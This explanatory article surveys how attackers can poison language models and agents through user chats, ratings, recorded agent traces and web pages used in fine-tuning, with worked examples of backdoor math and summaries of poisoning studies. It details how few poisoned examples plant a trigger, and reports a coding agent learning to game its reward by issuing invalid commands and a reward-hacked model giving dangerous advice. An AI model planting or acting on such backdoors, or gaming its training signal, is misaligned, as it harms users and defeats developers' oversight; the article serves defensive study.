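# Poisoning language-model agents through user data used in fine-tuning

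## How a model comes to learn from its users, and how that can be abused

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the material a machine-learning system learns from. For a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that material is mostly text, and the attacker's aim is to change how the finished model answers or acts. Companies continue to train their models on what people write to them, how people rate the answers, and records of the work the models do on websites and in other software. Anyone who supplies some of this material has a small influence on the next version of the model, so an attacker does not need to break into the company that trains it.

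Researchers studied poisoning in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, before they studied it in language models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing models for poison, summarizes the early attacks, which lowered a classifier's accuracy, made it mislabel chosen pictures, or planted a response to a particular visual pattern. While a corrupted classifier gives a wrong label, a corrupted language model may give wrong medical advice, and one that can operate other software may send a customer's data to a stranger.

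### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine the text it produces in response to other text. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to continue passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" both for updates to every weight and for less resource-intensive methods that train only a small add-on.

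In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input *x* with an answer *y*. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the average of −log *p_θ*(*y* | *x*), which makes the answers in the examples more probable. The formula does not measure whether an answer is true, so in a set of *N* examples, a wrong answer to a medical question has the same weight in the average, 1/*N*, as a right one.

Preference tuning uses judgements about a model's answers to make highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Often the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Poisoned data can then affect the language model indirectly. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains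 that a reward model trained on corrupted examples passes the corruption on to the language model.

Developers use both methods for alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment training changes the same weights as any other fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning can partly undo it. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even entirely benign examples can compromise the safety behaviour of a model that has had alignment training.

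An agent is a language model that acts over several steps by using tools, websites or other software. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer builds one by picking an existing model, gathering traces, and fine-tuning the model on them. A trace is the record of one session, written (*o*₁, *a*₁), …, (*o*_T, *a*_T), where each *o* is what the agent saw at that step, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and each *a* is what it did next. Supervised fine-tuning on traces works like supervised fine-tuning on text, except that the model learns to produce actions instead of answers. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a strong "teacher" model work on live websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on those traces.

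### Where outsiders' material comes in

By September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Business customers usually have different terms. Material from outsiders can enter fine-tuning data in four ways: as examples and chats they submit, ratings they give, agent sessions they record or take part in, and pages or tool outputs an agent reads during a recorded session.

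Google's terms mention all four. Under the August 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, a user who leaves the "Keep Activity" setting on allows Google to train generative models on chats, feedback and information from websites visited with Gemini. Google also collects the steps Gemini takes to complete a task and information from third-party tools the user has connected, and it lists improving its models among the uses of this data. Google's *We're updating controls in the Gemini app* announces a setting that lets people keep their chat history while refusing its use in training. Terms like these establish what a company may do, but they don't disclose how much of the material is selected for a fine-tuning set, and for most products nobody outside the company knows.

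Some training data comes from examples that people submit and from their chats. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points to Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions that anyone may add to, and to OpenAI's use of prompts that customers had typed into its online interface. It assumes an attacker who can place roughly 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and has no access to the model's weights. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) assumes an outside data supplier who can add a small fraction of the fine-tuning data but cannot alter the model's design, run the training, choose its settings, or change what users later type.

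Someone who submits a complete example writes both the question and the answer. A chat user writes only one side of the conversation, and the company may replace the model's replies with better ones written by its own staff. Even then, an attacker may still be able to poison the model. Wan and colleagues distinguish "dirty-label" poison, in which the attacker attaches whatever answer suits the purpose, from "clean-label" poison, in which every answer is correct and the harm comes from the choice of inputs. Dirty-label examples are suited to attacking a developer who takes in data automatically, while clean-label examples can get past a human checker and would still work if the developer wrote all the answers.

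**Ratings.** A user who rates an answer chooses only the rating, while the model writes the answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if they have opted out of training in general.

Companies also train models on reactions that few users would think of as ratings. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so training favours showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted.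 The model handled over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new model for regressions and releases it. According to Jain, most providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label answers, and release a new model only every few months.

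An attacker who poisons a model through user feedback can reward or punish its answers, and can influence those answers through the prompt. The attacker cannot dictate an answer the model would never give, and honest votes may outnumber hostile ones. But the model is trained on the feedback as the company records it, even when that differs from what the company intended. Jackson and colleagues report that they at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, and that Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. No attacker was involved, but researchers have exploited the same weakness in attacks on ratings.

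Users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can rate a session and submit it publicly, which the project encourages to build an open corpus of training examples. An attacker who supplies finished session records, or traces, controls both what the agent appears to have seen and done. The software around an agent accepts only a fixed set of actions, and Boisvert and colleagues note that a trace with any other action would at best teach the model to produce commands that fail. The attacker therefore has to know the agent's public interface, but not its weights or the details of the training run.

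Logs are harder to forge in commercial products, because the provider normally keeps them and users can only influence what happens in the recorded interactions. But more people can now do this. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) said that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on interactions with its coding assistant Copilot from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opted out. In the year before, GitHub had drawn its interaction data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company.

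**Editable pages and tool outputs.** An attacker can poison the training data without submitting anything, by controlling a web page or tool that a teacher agent reads while the developer records the agent's actions. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. Hidden instructions in the page lead the teacher into a harmful action, and the recording carries that action into the student's training set. The attacker controls what the page contains, but not whether the teacher visits it, whether the teacher obeys, or whether the developer keeps the session.

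Companies can narrow this route by excluding some data from training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on data from Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, when a user allows it, but excludes raw content from connectors, which are links to outside services such as Google Drive. Connector content can be included only if it is copied directly into the conversation.

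*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that anyone can put text on the web for a pretraining crawler to find, whereas attacks on later stages, such as fine-tuning, assume access that an arbitrary web user doesn't have. This is a fair description of datasets that a developer writes in-house or buys from a vetted supplier, but it fits poorly with a product where anyone can add material to the fine-tuning pool with a free account and a thumbs button. A better argument that fine-tuning is less exposed is that developers can select which user data to train on. Human reviewers at Google, for instance, look at a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, so a crude attempt to teach bad advice might produce a correction instead.

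### A symptom checker, and the terms for describing an attack

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an online symptom checker and retrains it on 40,000 conversations with users. Users imported some of these conversations, including the assistant's answers, from other services. An attacker made 100 of them, and in each one the assistant tells a person whose symptoms call for urgent care to rest at home. The poison count is 100. The poison share, the count divided by the size of the whole training set, is 100/40,000, or 0.25%.

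Suppose first that all 100 conversations contain a certain harmless-looking phrase, and that clean conversations, the ones no attacker has influenced, almost never do. The phrase is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches on the planted behaviour. A behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that follows a malicious policy *π*† when the trigger *t* is part of what the agent observes, and the normal policy *π** otherwise. The symptom checker learns sound advice from the clean conversations, which rarely contain the phrase and so do little to contradict what the poisoned ones teach about it. The company therefore sees normal answers when it tests the retrained checker on ordinary questions, which don't contain the trigger.

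Now suppose that the 100 conversations share no phrase. Each plainly describes a sudden, severe headache, followed by the same bad advice. After retraining, the checker tends to play down such headaches for every user who reports one. This is an untriggered bias, a planted behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs. It should be harder to plant, since the clean conversations about headaches train the checker against it. It is also easier to find by chance if the company's tests include enough questions about headaches.

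The line between the two versions is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues in another language among the triggers researchers have used, and conclude that a trigger is better thought of as a conditional pattern than as one string of characters. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* the pattern is an emotional style of writing. This suits an attacker who cannot control later inputs, because distressed people may well write that way unprompted. If the trigger is a topic such as headaches, the backdoor and the bias are nearly the same thing, and the effect in practice depends on how much ordinary use meets the condition.

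The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, testers measure it on inputs that contain the trigger, then repeat the test without the trigger to see whether the behaviour stays hidden. If the invented checker gives the bad advice in 150 of 200 test questions with the phrase, the rate is 75%. For an untriggered bias, testers need to compare the poisoned model with a clean one, because a clean model also makes mistakes. A rate of 30% on headache questions shows a large effect if a clean checker errs 2% of the time, but a small one if it errs 25% of the time. Experiments on agents usually also report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, because people would soon notice an attack that ruined the agent.

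The number of poisoned conversations can stay the same while their share of the data changes. If the company collected 400,000 conversations instead of 40,000 and the attacker still made 100, the share would fall from 0.25% to 0.025%. The count measures the attacker's work, and in several experiments a small count has been enough to poison the model. The share is a better guide to whether a human reviewer will find the attack. If 100 of 40,000 conversations are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 61% chance of seeing no poisoned ones, and a reviewer who does see one still has to recognise it.

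### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Prompt injection is one of two attacks on language models that resemble poisoning and are often covered in the same news stories. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it is working, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends once the text is no longer in what the model reads. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), therefore treats prompt injection as a separate risk.

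Memory poisoning lasts longer because many agents keep notes from one session to the next in a store outside the model. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent misleading messages to personal assistant agents. In their illustration, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries, and about 60% later took effect. An attacker can also plant false information in the document collections from which many systems retrieve passages before they answer. In both cases the false information is in a database, and an administrator who finds it can delete it.

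OWASP counts tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which retrieval systems store text, as data poisoning. Li and colleagues count only attacks that change the model's weights, which excludes those that work only through prompts or retrieved content. The second definition is more useful to someone who has to repair the damage, because poisoned weights contain no entry to delete and affect every user of the model, including those who never opened the attacker's page or received the attacker's email. The company has to go back to an earlier version of the model or train the behaviour out.

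A prompt injection that misleads an agent for a single session can also affect later models if the provider records that session and trains on it. The injected action becomes a poisoned example, and the next model may repeat it when similar text appears, even with no instruction on the page. A session that goes wrong because of a false memory could enter the training data in the same way.

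## Poisoned instruction examples and how many an attacker needs

In 2023, Wan and colleagues tested how much an outsider could change a model by submitting examples to a public collection of written tasks. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an open language model, on ten sets of about 500 examples each. Half the sets asked whether a text was positive or negative in tone, and half asked whether it was toxic. In five of the ten sets, they planted examples containing a film character's name. They wanted the model to judge any text containing that name to be positive.

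They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks that the model had not seen in training, such as judging food reviews and spotting hate speech. After training on 100 poisoned examples with false labels, about 2% of the data, the model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. With 100 correctly labeled poisoned examples, the figure was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. The model's accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. The method also worked with an insulting phrase, which the model treated as a sign of praise.

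Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail on every kind of task at once. They trained it on 756 tasks, with poisoned examples that taught it to answer with the trigger phrase alone. On new tasks, it often answered texts containing the phrase with a single character. The damage depended heavily on how many tasks contained poisoned examples. When they put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, the phrase lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points.

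### Ten examples without a trigger phrase

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured an attack that uses far fewer examples and no trigger phrase. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones from 20 tasks. The poisoned examples all belonged to a 21st task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their answers mentioned a year, animal, place or person that the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model mentioned the attacker's choice in new answers to the same task.

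The experiments covered 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (weights). On the poem task, the average success rate across all versions of the attack was 38.8%. For 11 of the 12 models, the version that worked best on that model succeeded more than 70% of the time. The planted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks. Two story-writing tasks were harder to poison, with average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%.

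The attack's success depended heavily on how Sun and colleagues wrote the ten examples. Mentioning a fixed word five times in each answer instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. In another version, each answer mentioned some year from a list of 56. The poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had learned to mention years in general. A developer who searched the training data for the years in a model's answers would find no poisoned examples for most of them.

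The training method mattered even more. The average success rate was 43.1% when Sun and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to the model, and 4.7% when they updated every weight. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer weights. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was ten times higher for LoRA, and this may explain part of the gap. In a separate comparison, training the models to reproduce the instructions as well as the answers cut the success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

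### Varying the clean data

These experiments show that a few poisoned examples can be enough, but their training sets were also small. Ten poisoned examples that work in a set of 1,000 might have no effect in a set of 100,000. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately.

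Their main fine-tuning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that has already had alignment training and refuses most harmful requests. The attacker wants it to comply when a request contains the trigger, and to keep refusing otherwise. Souly and colleagues built each training set from three kinds of data:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals
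- harmful requests with the trigger, followed by harmful answers

Only the harmful requests with the trigger count as poisoned. Each training set had as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a set of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones also had 100 refusals and 800 ordinary instructions. The model was trained on each example once.

Besides the attack success rate, Souly and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refused. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share it refused when the requests contained phrases similar to the trigger. A low near-trigger accuracy would mean that many phrases activate the backdoor, which makes it easier to discover by accident.

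The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate, although it reduced the poison share a hundredfold. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high. For *β* poisoned examples in a training set of *n*, Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

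The success rate stays constant as *n* grows if 0.86^*β* · ln *n* stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, which an attacker can offset with ln(5/3)/ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4 more poisoned examples. The curve is more useful for this comparison than for predicting exact success rates, because it can never exceed 86%, while one poisoned model complied with 96% of triggered requests.

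That model had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the same fine-tuning without poison lowered the score to 50%. The drop therefore came from the fine-tuning data in general, which contained no multiple-choice questions. The lower score might have alerted a careful developer, but one who compared the two models would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

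Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high success rate. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. The amount of clean data again made little difference.

Souly and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a harmless backdoor that made it answer English questions in German. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In training sets of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

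All these results come from shuffled data. When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the start of Llama's training, the attack mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. When the poison came at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked about as well as they did when shuffled, but 20 did not work at all. If the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it often does in practice, poison at the end had little effect. A company that retrains every few hours on fresh user data, as Cursor does, can shuffle data only within each round, so an attacker may have to keep supplying poison.

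In pretraining, too, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says gibberish was a convenient target because it can be measured without fine-tuning. A backdoor that produces more complicated behaviour could require more examples.

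### Why the count decides when there is a trigger

The Llama experiment did not test whether 10,000 refusals would cancel out 100 poisoned examples, because the number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples and the extra clean data consisted of ordinary instructions. The German experiment comes closer to such a test. All of its clean examples were English questions with English answers, so they differed from the poisoned ones only in the trigger and the language of the reply. Increasing the number of clean examples 100-fold still made little difference.

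A small model of the symptom checker shows why. Consider only conversations in which the symptoms call for urgent care, and let *p* be the probability that the checker tells the person to rest at home. Let *t* be 1 if the conversation contains the trigger phrase and 0 if it doesn't. A logistic model, the standard simple model for a choice between two outcomes, sets

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*b* + *wt*)))

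Here *b* determines how likely the bad advice is without the phrase, and the phrase's weight *w* determines how much adding the phrase changes that likelihood. The model has a backdoor when *w* is large and positive.

Each training conversation has a label *y*, which is 1 if the conversation contains the bad advice and 0 if it contains good advice. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. The derivative of this quantity is *p* − *y* with respect to *b*, and (*p* − *y*)*t* with respect to *w*. Each training step moves *b* and *w* slightly in the direction opposite to these derivatives.

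In a clean conversation, *t* is 0, so the derivative with respect to *w*, the weight of the phrase, is zero. Clean conversations therefore leave *w* unchanged, however many there are. In every poisoned conversation, *t* and *y* are both 1, so the step raises *w* in proportion to 1 − *p*.

When training goes through the data once, adding clean conversations doesn't dilute the poison. Each example has a weight of only 1/*N* in the average that training minimizes, but the number of steps grows with *N*. With ten times as many conversations, the poisoned ones appear in a tenth as large a share of the steps, but there are ten times as many steps, so the total push on *w* stays the same. The share would matter if the company stopped after a fixed number of steps, because the model would then see fewer of the poisoned conversations.

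Suppose, for example, that *w* starts at zero and each poisoned conversation raises it by 0.1 × (1 − *p*). Suppose also that the clean data has taught the checker to give the bad advice in only 1% of urgent cases without the phrase, so *b* ≈ −4.6. After 100 poisoned conversations, *w* is about 6.0, and the checker gives the bad advice in about 80% of urgent cases with the phrase.

If the company collects 400,000 conversations instead of 40,000, the additional clean ones might reduce the ordinary error rate to 0.1%, or *b* ≈ −6.9. The same 100 poisoned conversations then raise *w* to about 7.7, and the checker gives the bad advice in about 69% of cases with the phrase. Although the poisoned share has fallen by a factor of ten, the attacker could return to 80% with 23 more poisoned conversations. More clean data helps in this model only by making the checker more certain of the right answer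 before the phrase is added.

The same derivative accounts for several of the experimental results. A higher learning rate makes each push larger, so fewer poisoned examples are needed. Extra passes through the data repeat the pushes. In one experiment by Wan and colleagues, the success rate was 21.4% after two passes and 92.8% after ten. Correctly labelled poison was weaker, which also fits the derivative. If a text is plainly positive, the model already gives the label "positive" a high probability, so 1 − *p* is small and the trigger phrase gains little weight. Wan and colleagues used this reasoning to select positive texts that a model was likely to misclassify as negative.

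The argument depends on the phrase being rare. If 100 clean conversations also contained it, they would push *w* down while the 100 poisoned ones pushed it up, and with enough training *p* would settle at 50% for conversations with the phrase. A real language model also has no separate weight for each phrase. It may respond to a trigger partly through features that clean text shares, in which case clean examples can weaken the backdoor. In at least one experiment, adding clean data made the poison stronger, which the logistic model does not predict.

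### Why the share matters without a trigger

Without a trigger, honest and poisoned examples look alike to the model and pull the same weights in opposite directions. Suppose the symptom checker's data includes 200 honest conversations about a rare pattern of symptoms, all with the advice to seek urgent care. An attacker adds 50 conversations about the same pattern in which the advice is to rest at home. If the checker cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to give all 250 the same probability *p* of the bad advice. Their contribution to the total that training reduces is

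−50 ln *p* − 200 ln(1 − *p*)

The derivative, −50/*p* + 200/(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* = 50/(50 + 200), or 20%. The other 39,750 conversations do not appear in the formula, so the result for this pattern would still be 20% even if they all contained excellent advice about sprained ankles and chest infections.

If the checker picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, about one in five people with these symptoms will get the wrong advice. If it always gives the more likely answer, nobody will get the wrong advice until the attacker's conversations outnumber the honest ones.

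Here more data protects the company, provided that it includes the symptoms the attacker targets. With ten times as many conversations and the same mix of complaints, the data would contain 2,000 honest examples of the pattern, and the attacker's 50 would bring the probability of bad advice to only 2.4%. The attacker would need 500 false examples to bring it back to 20%. Common complaints are safer for the same reason. If 1,900 honest conversations describe a sudden, severe headache, 100 false ones bring the probability of bad advice to 5%.

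A poison share of the whole dataset can therefore be misleading. The 50 conversations are 0.125% of the checker's 40,000 but 20% of those about the rare pattern, and the second figure predicts the damage. This would help explain why researchers who trained clinical models to give wrong advice needed high poison shares, while Sun and colleagues needed only ten examples. The clean data in their experiment came from other tasks, so the ten poisoned examples were 1% of the training set but 100% of the examples of writing a poem from a title. The task therefore worked much like a trigger. In a large collection of real chats, the ten would be diluted by all the ordinary requests for a poem.

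The calculation also leaves out real models' medical knowledge from pretraining, which short fine-tuning may not overcome, and their tendency to apply what they learn about one set of symptoms to similar ones. Honest conversations about related conditions would probably lower the 20%, and false conversations about the targeted symptoms could spread some of the harm to those conditions.

For both kinds of attack, the relevant count is the number of poisoned examples that reach the training set, which may be far smaller than the number an attacker submits. If a company picks 40,000 conversations at random from a pool of 40 million, each has a one in 1,000 chance of selection, so an attacker who wants 100 in the training set has to submit about 100,000. If the pool doubles and the training set stays the same size, the attacker has to submit about 200,000. Souly and colleagues argue that growing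 datasets make poisoning easier, because there are more places to insert material while the required number barely changes. Their argument holds when a developer trains on nearly everything it collects. It is less convincing for a chat service that trains on a small random sample, unless the attacker can guess what kinds of conversation the company prefers.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

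Larger models usually learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether this makes them easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples that included up to 100 poisoned ones. One kind of poison taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them hostility towards a particular politician, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year than the one in the clean examples.

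Bowen and colleagues scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training, then estimated how the increase depended on model size within each family. With ten times as many parameters, a model's score rose by about 0.15 more on average for harmful requests and about 0.09 more for political bias. Both effects were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The estimate for the code backdoor was also positive, at about 0.06, but was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

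Google's Gemma-2 models were an exception, with larger versions being less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues noticed this family only after seeing the results. After a statistical correction for this, the probability of a reversed trend was still above 95% for harmful requests and political bias, but only 64% for the code backdoor. They don't know whether the large Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the smallest is unusually weak. If they leave the family out, the effect of size becomes significant for all three kinds of poison. That only modestly supports a general rule, because dropping the one family that contradicts a trend will make the trend look stronger.

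Other experiments also give mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. When Wan and colleagues used 100 falsely labelled examples to make a phrase seem positive, the attack worked more than twice as often on a model with 3 billion parameters as on one with 770 million. But in their attack on all tasks, the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's scores by 36.9 points and an 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0. Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship with model size after accounting for the design of the poison. Size alone does not reliably protect a model, and how much it adds to the risk seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

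Bowen and colleagues also found some evidence that 100 poisoned examples are not enough for every backdoor. Of the four GPT models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, only GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor to a moderate degree, and only with the full 100 poisoned examples. The trigger may have made this attack harder. The clean and poisoned prompts both asked for help with a web application and stated a year, so a model had to learn opposite behaviours from a small difference between them. In the other two attacks, the clean data were book passages that contained no refusals or balanced articles about the politician, so little in the training set counteracted the poison.

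In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, reported that she had backdoored a coding model with ten poisoned examples. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to follow different conventions when writing JavaScript, even when a user told it not to. She then trained the model to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and she found larger models easier to compromise.

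The account doesn't give the number of clean examples or a success rate, so her ten cannot be compared directly with the 50 to 90 in the German experiment. She also ran the fine-tuning herself, so she could choose the learning rate, the number of passes and all the other data, which someone who slips ten examples into a company's collection cannot do. Her demonstration applies most directly to people who download modified models from strangers. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) warns of this danger as well as of poisoned training data, but notes no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

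## An experiment in which clean data strengthened the poison

In the experiments so far, clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. The name comes from homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

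### Number lists that made a model answer in German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait of the "teacher" model that wrote its training data, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer everything in German. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers for users who gave a particular first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only correctly formatted lists of whole numbers and discarded any with culturally loaded numbers such as 13 and 666. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German.

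The same model wrote the clean examples without the German instruction, for users who gave other names or no name. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, for ten passes through the data. They then asked it for short stories, fun facts, advice and other things unrelated to numbers, and counted how many answers were in German.

A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, 72.0% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name were in German. It never answered in German to control prompts, which had another name or none, and almost always answered them in English.

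Because the number of passes was fixed, the larger training set also meant more training steps. To check whether the extra steps caused the effect, Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. That student gave no German answers. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

They also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the same mixture gave 36.7%, and the peak came when 35% were poisoned. The rate rose and fell in both sets of runs, but the height of the peak is uncertain. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, the rate rose from 0% to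 98.7% when they added clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones.

### Bird names, gamed tasks and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the effect in data that no teacher model had written. They used questions asking for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Earlier work had shown that training on such answers can make a model respond to unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century.

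After being fine-tuned on 600 of these examples, all containing the trigger name, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of general questions that included the name. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 clean examples, with names from the same book that are still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. For other names, the rate stayed at or below about 6%.

The model that judged these answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from Gemma that the judge had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% had a coherent persona, and many of the others contained just a few archaic fragments. If the same correction applies to Qwen3-8B, its rate falls from 71.9% to about 40%, which is still far above the rate without clean data.

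Another experiment is closer to what AI companies do. An inoculation prompt is an instruction added during training that openly asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and not show it when the instruction is absent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used such prompts in training its production models.

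Clarke and colleagues put one on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated measure without doing what the task is for. In one example, the user asks for a definition and says it will be graded on its proportion of technical terms, and the assistant replies with a string of technical terms. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, written under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

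Every training set had 970 examples. When all were poisoned, 6.7% of the student's answers to open-ended questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 194 were poisoned and the other 776 were clean, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary instruction. Although nothing in the training data resembled such advice, one of the misaligned answers told a user whose four-year-old niece might have swallowed a button battery that the girl would be fine and there was no need to call anyone.

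Each percentage comes from the worst of a run's five checkpoints, which inflates it slightly. Students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method. The inflation is too small to explain the increase to 15.7%, but the 6.7% for pure poison is hardly distinguishable from no effect.

In the last experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a small image-recognition network instead of a language model. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Although these four digits had never been poisoned, adding the patch made the network misread 9.8% of them as sevens. This rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set. Without the patch, the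 network almost never called these four digits sevens.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence that extra training doesn't explain why clean data strengthened the poison. Every run had the same number of steps, so adding the clean images reduced the number of times the network saw each poisoned image from about 38 to about 8.

### What clean examples rule out

Having learned from the poison alone, the network labelled 83.5% of the images of 0 to 4 as sevens even when they had no patch. It had connected the false label with the digits themselves, so the patch had little effect on how it labelled a 5 or a 9. Clean images of 0 to 4 contradict that connection, which leaves the patch as the only feature that predicts the false label.

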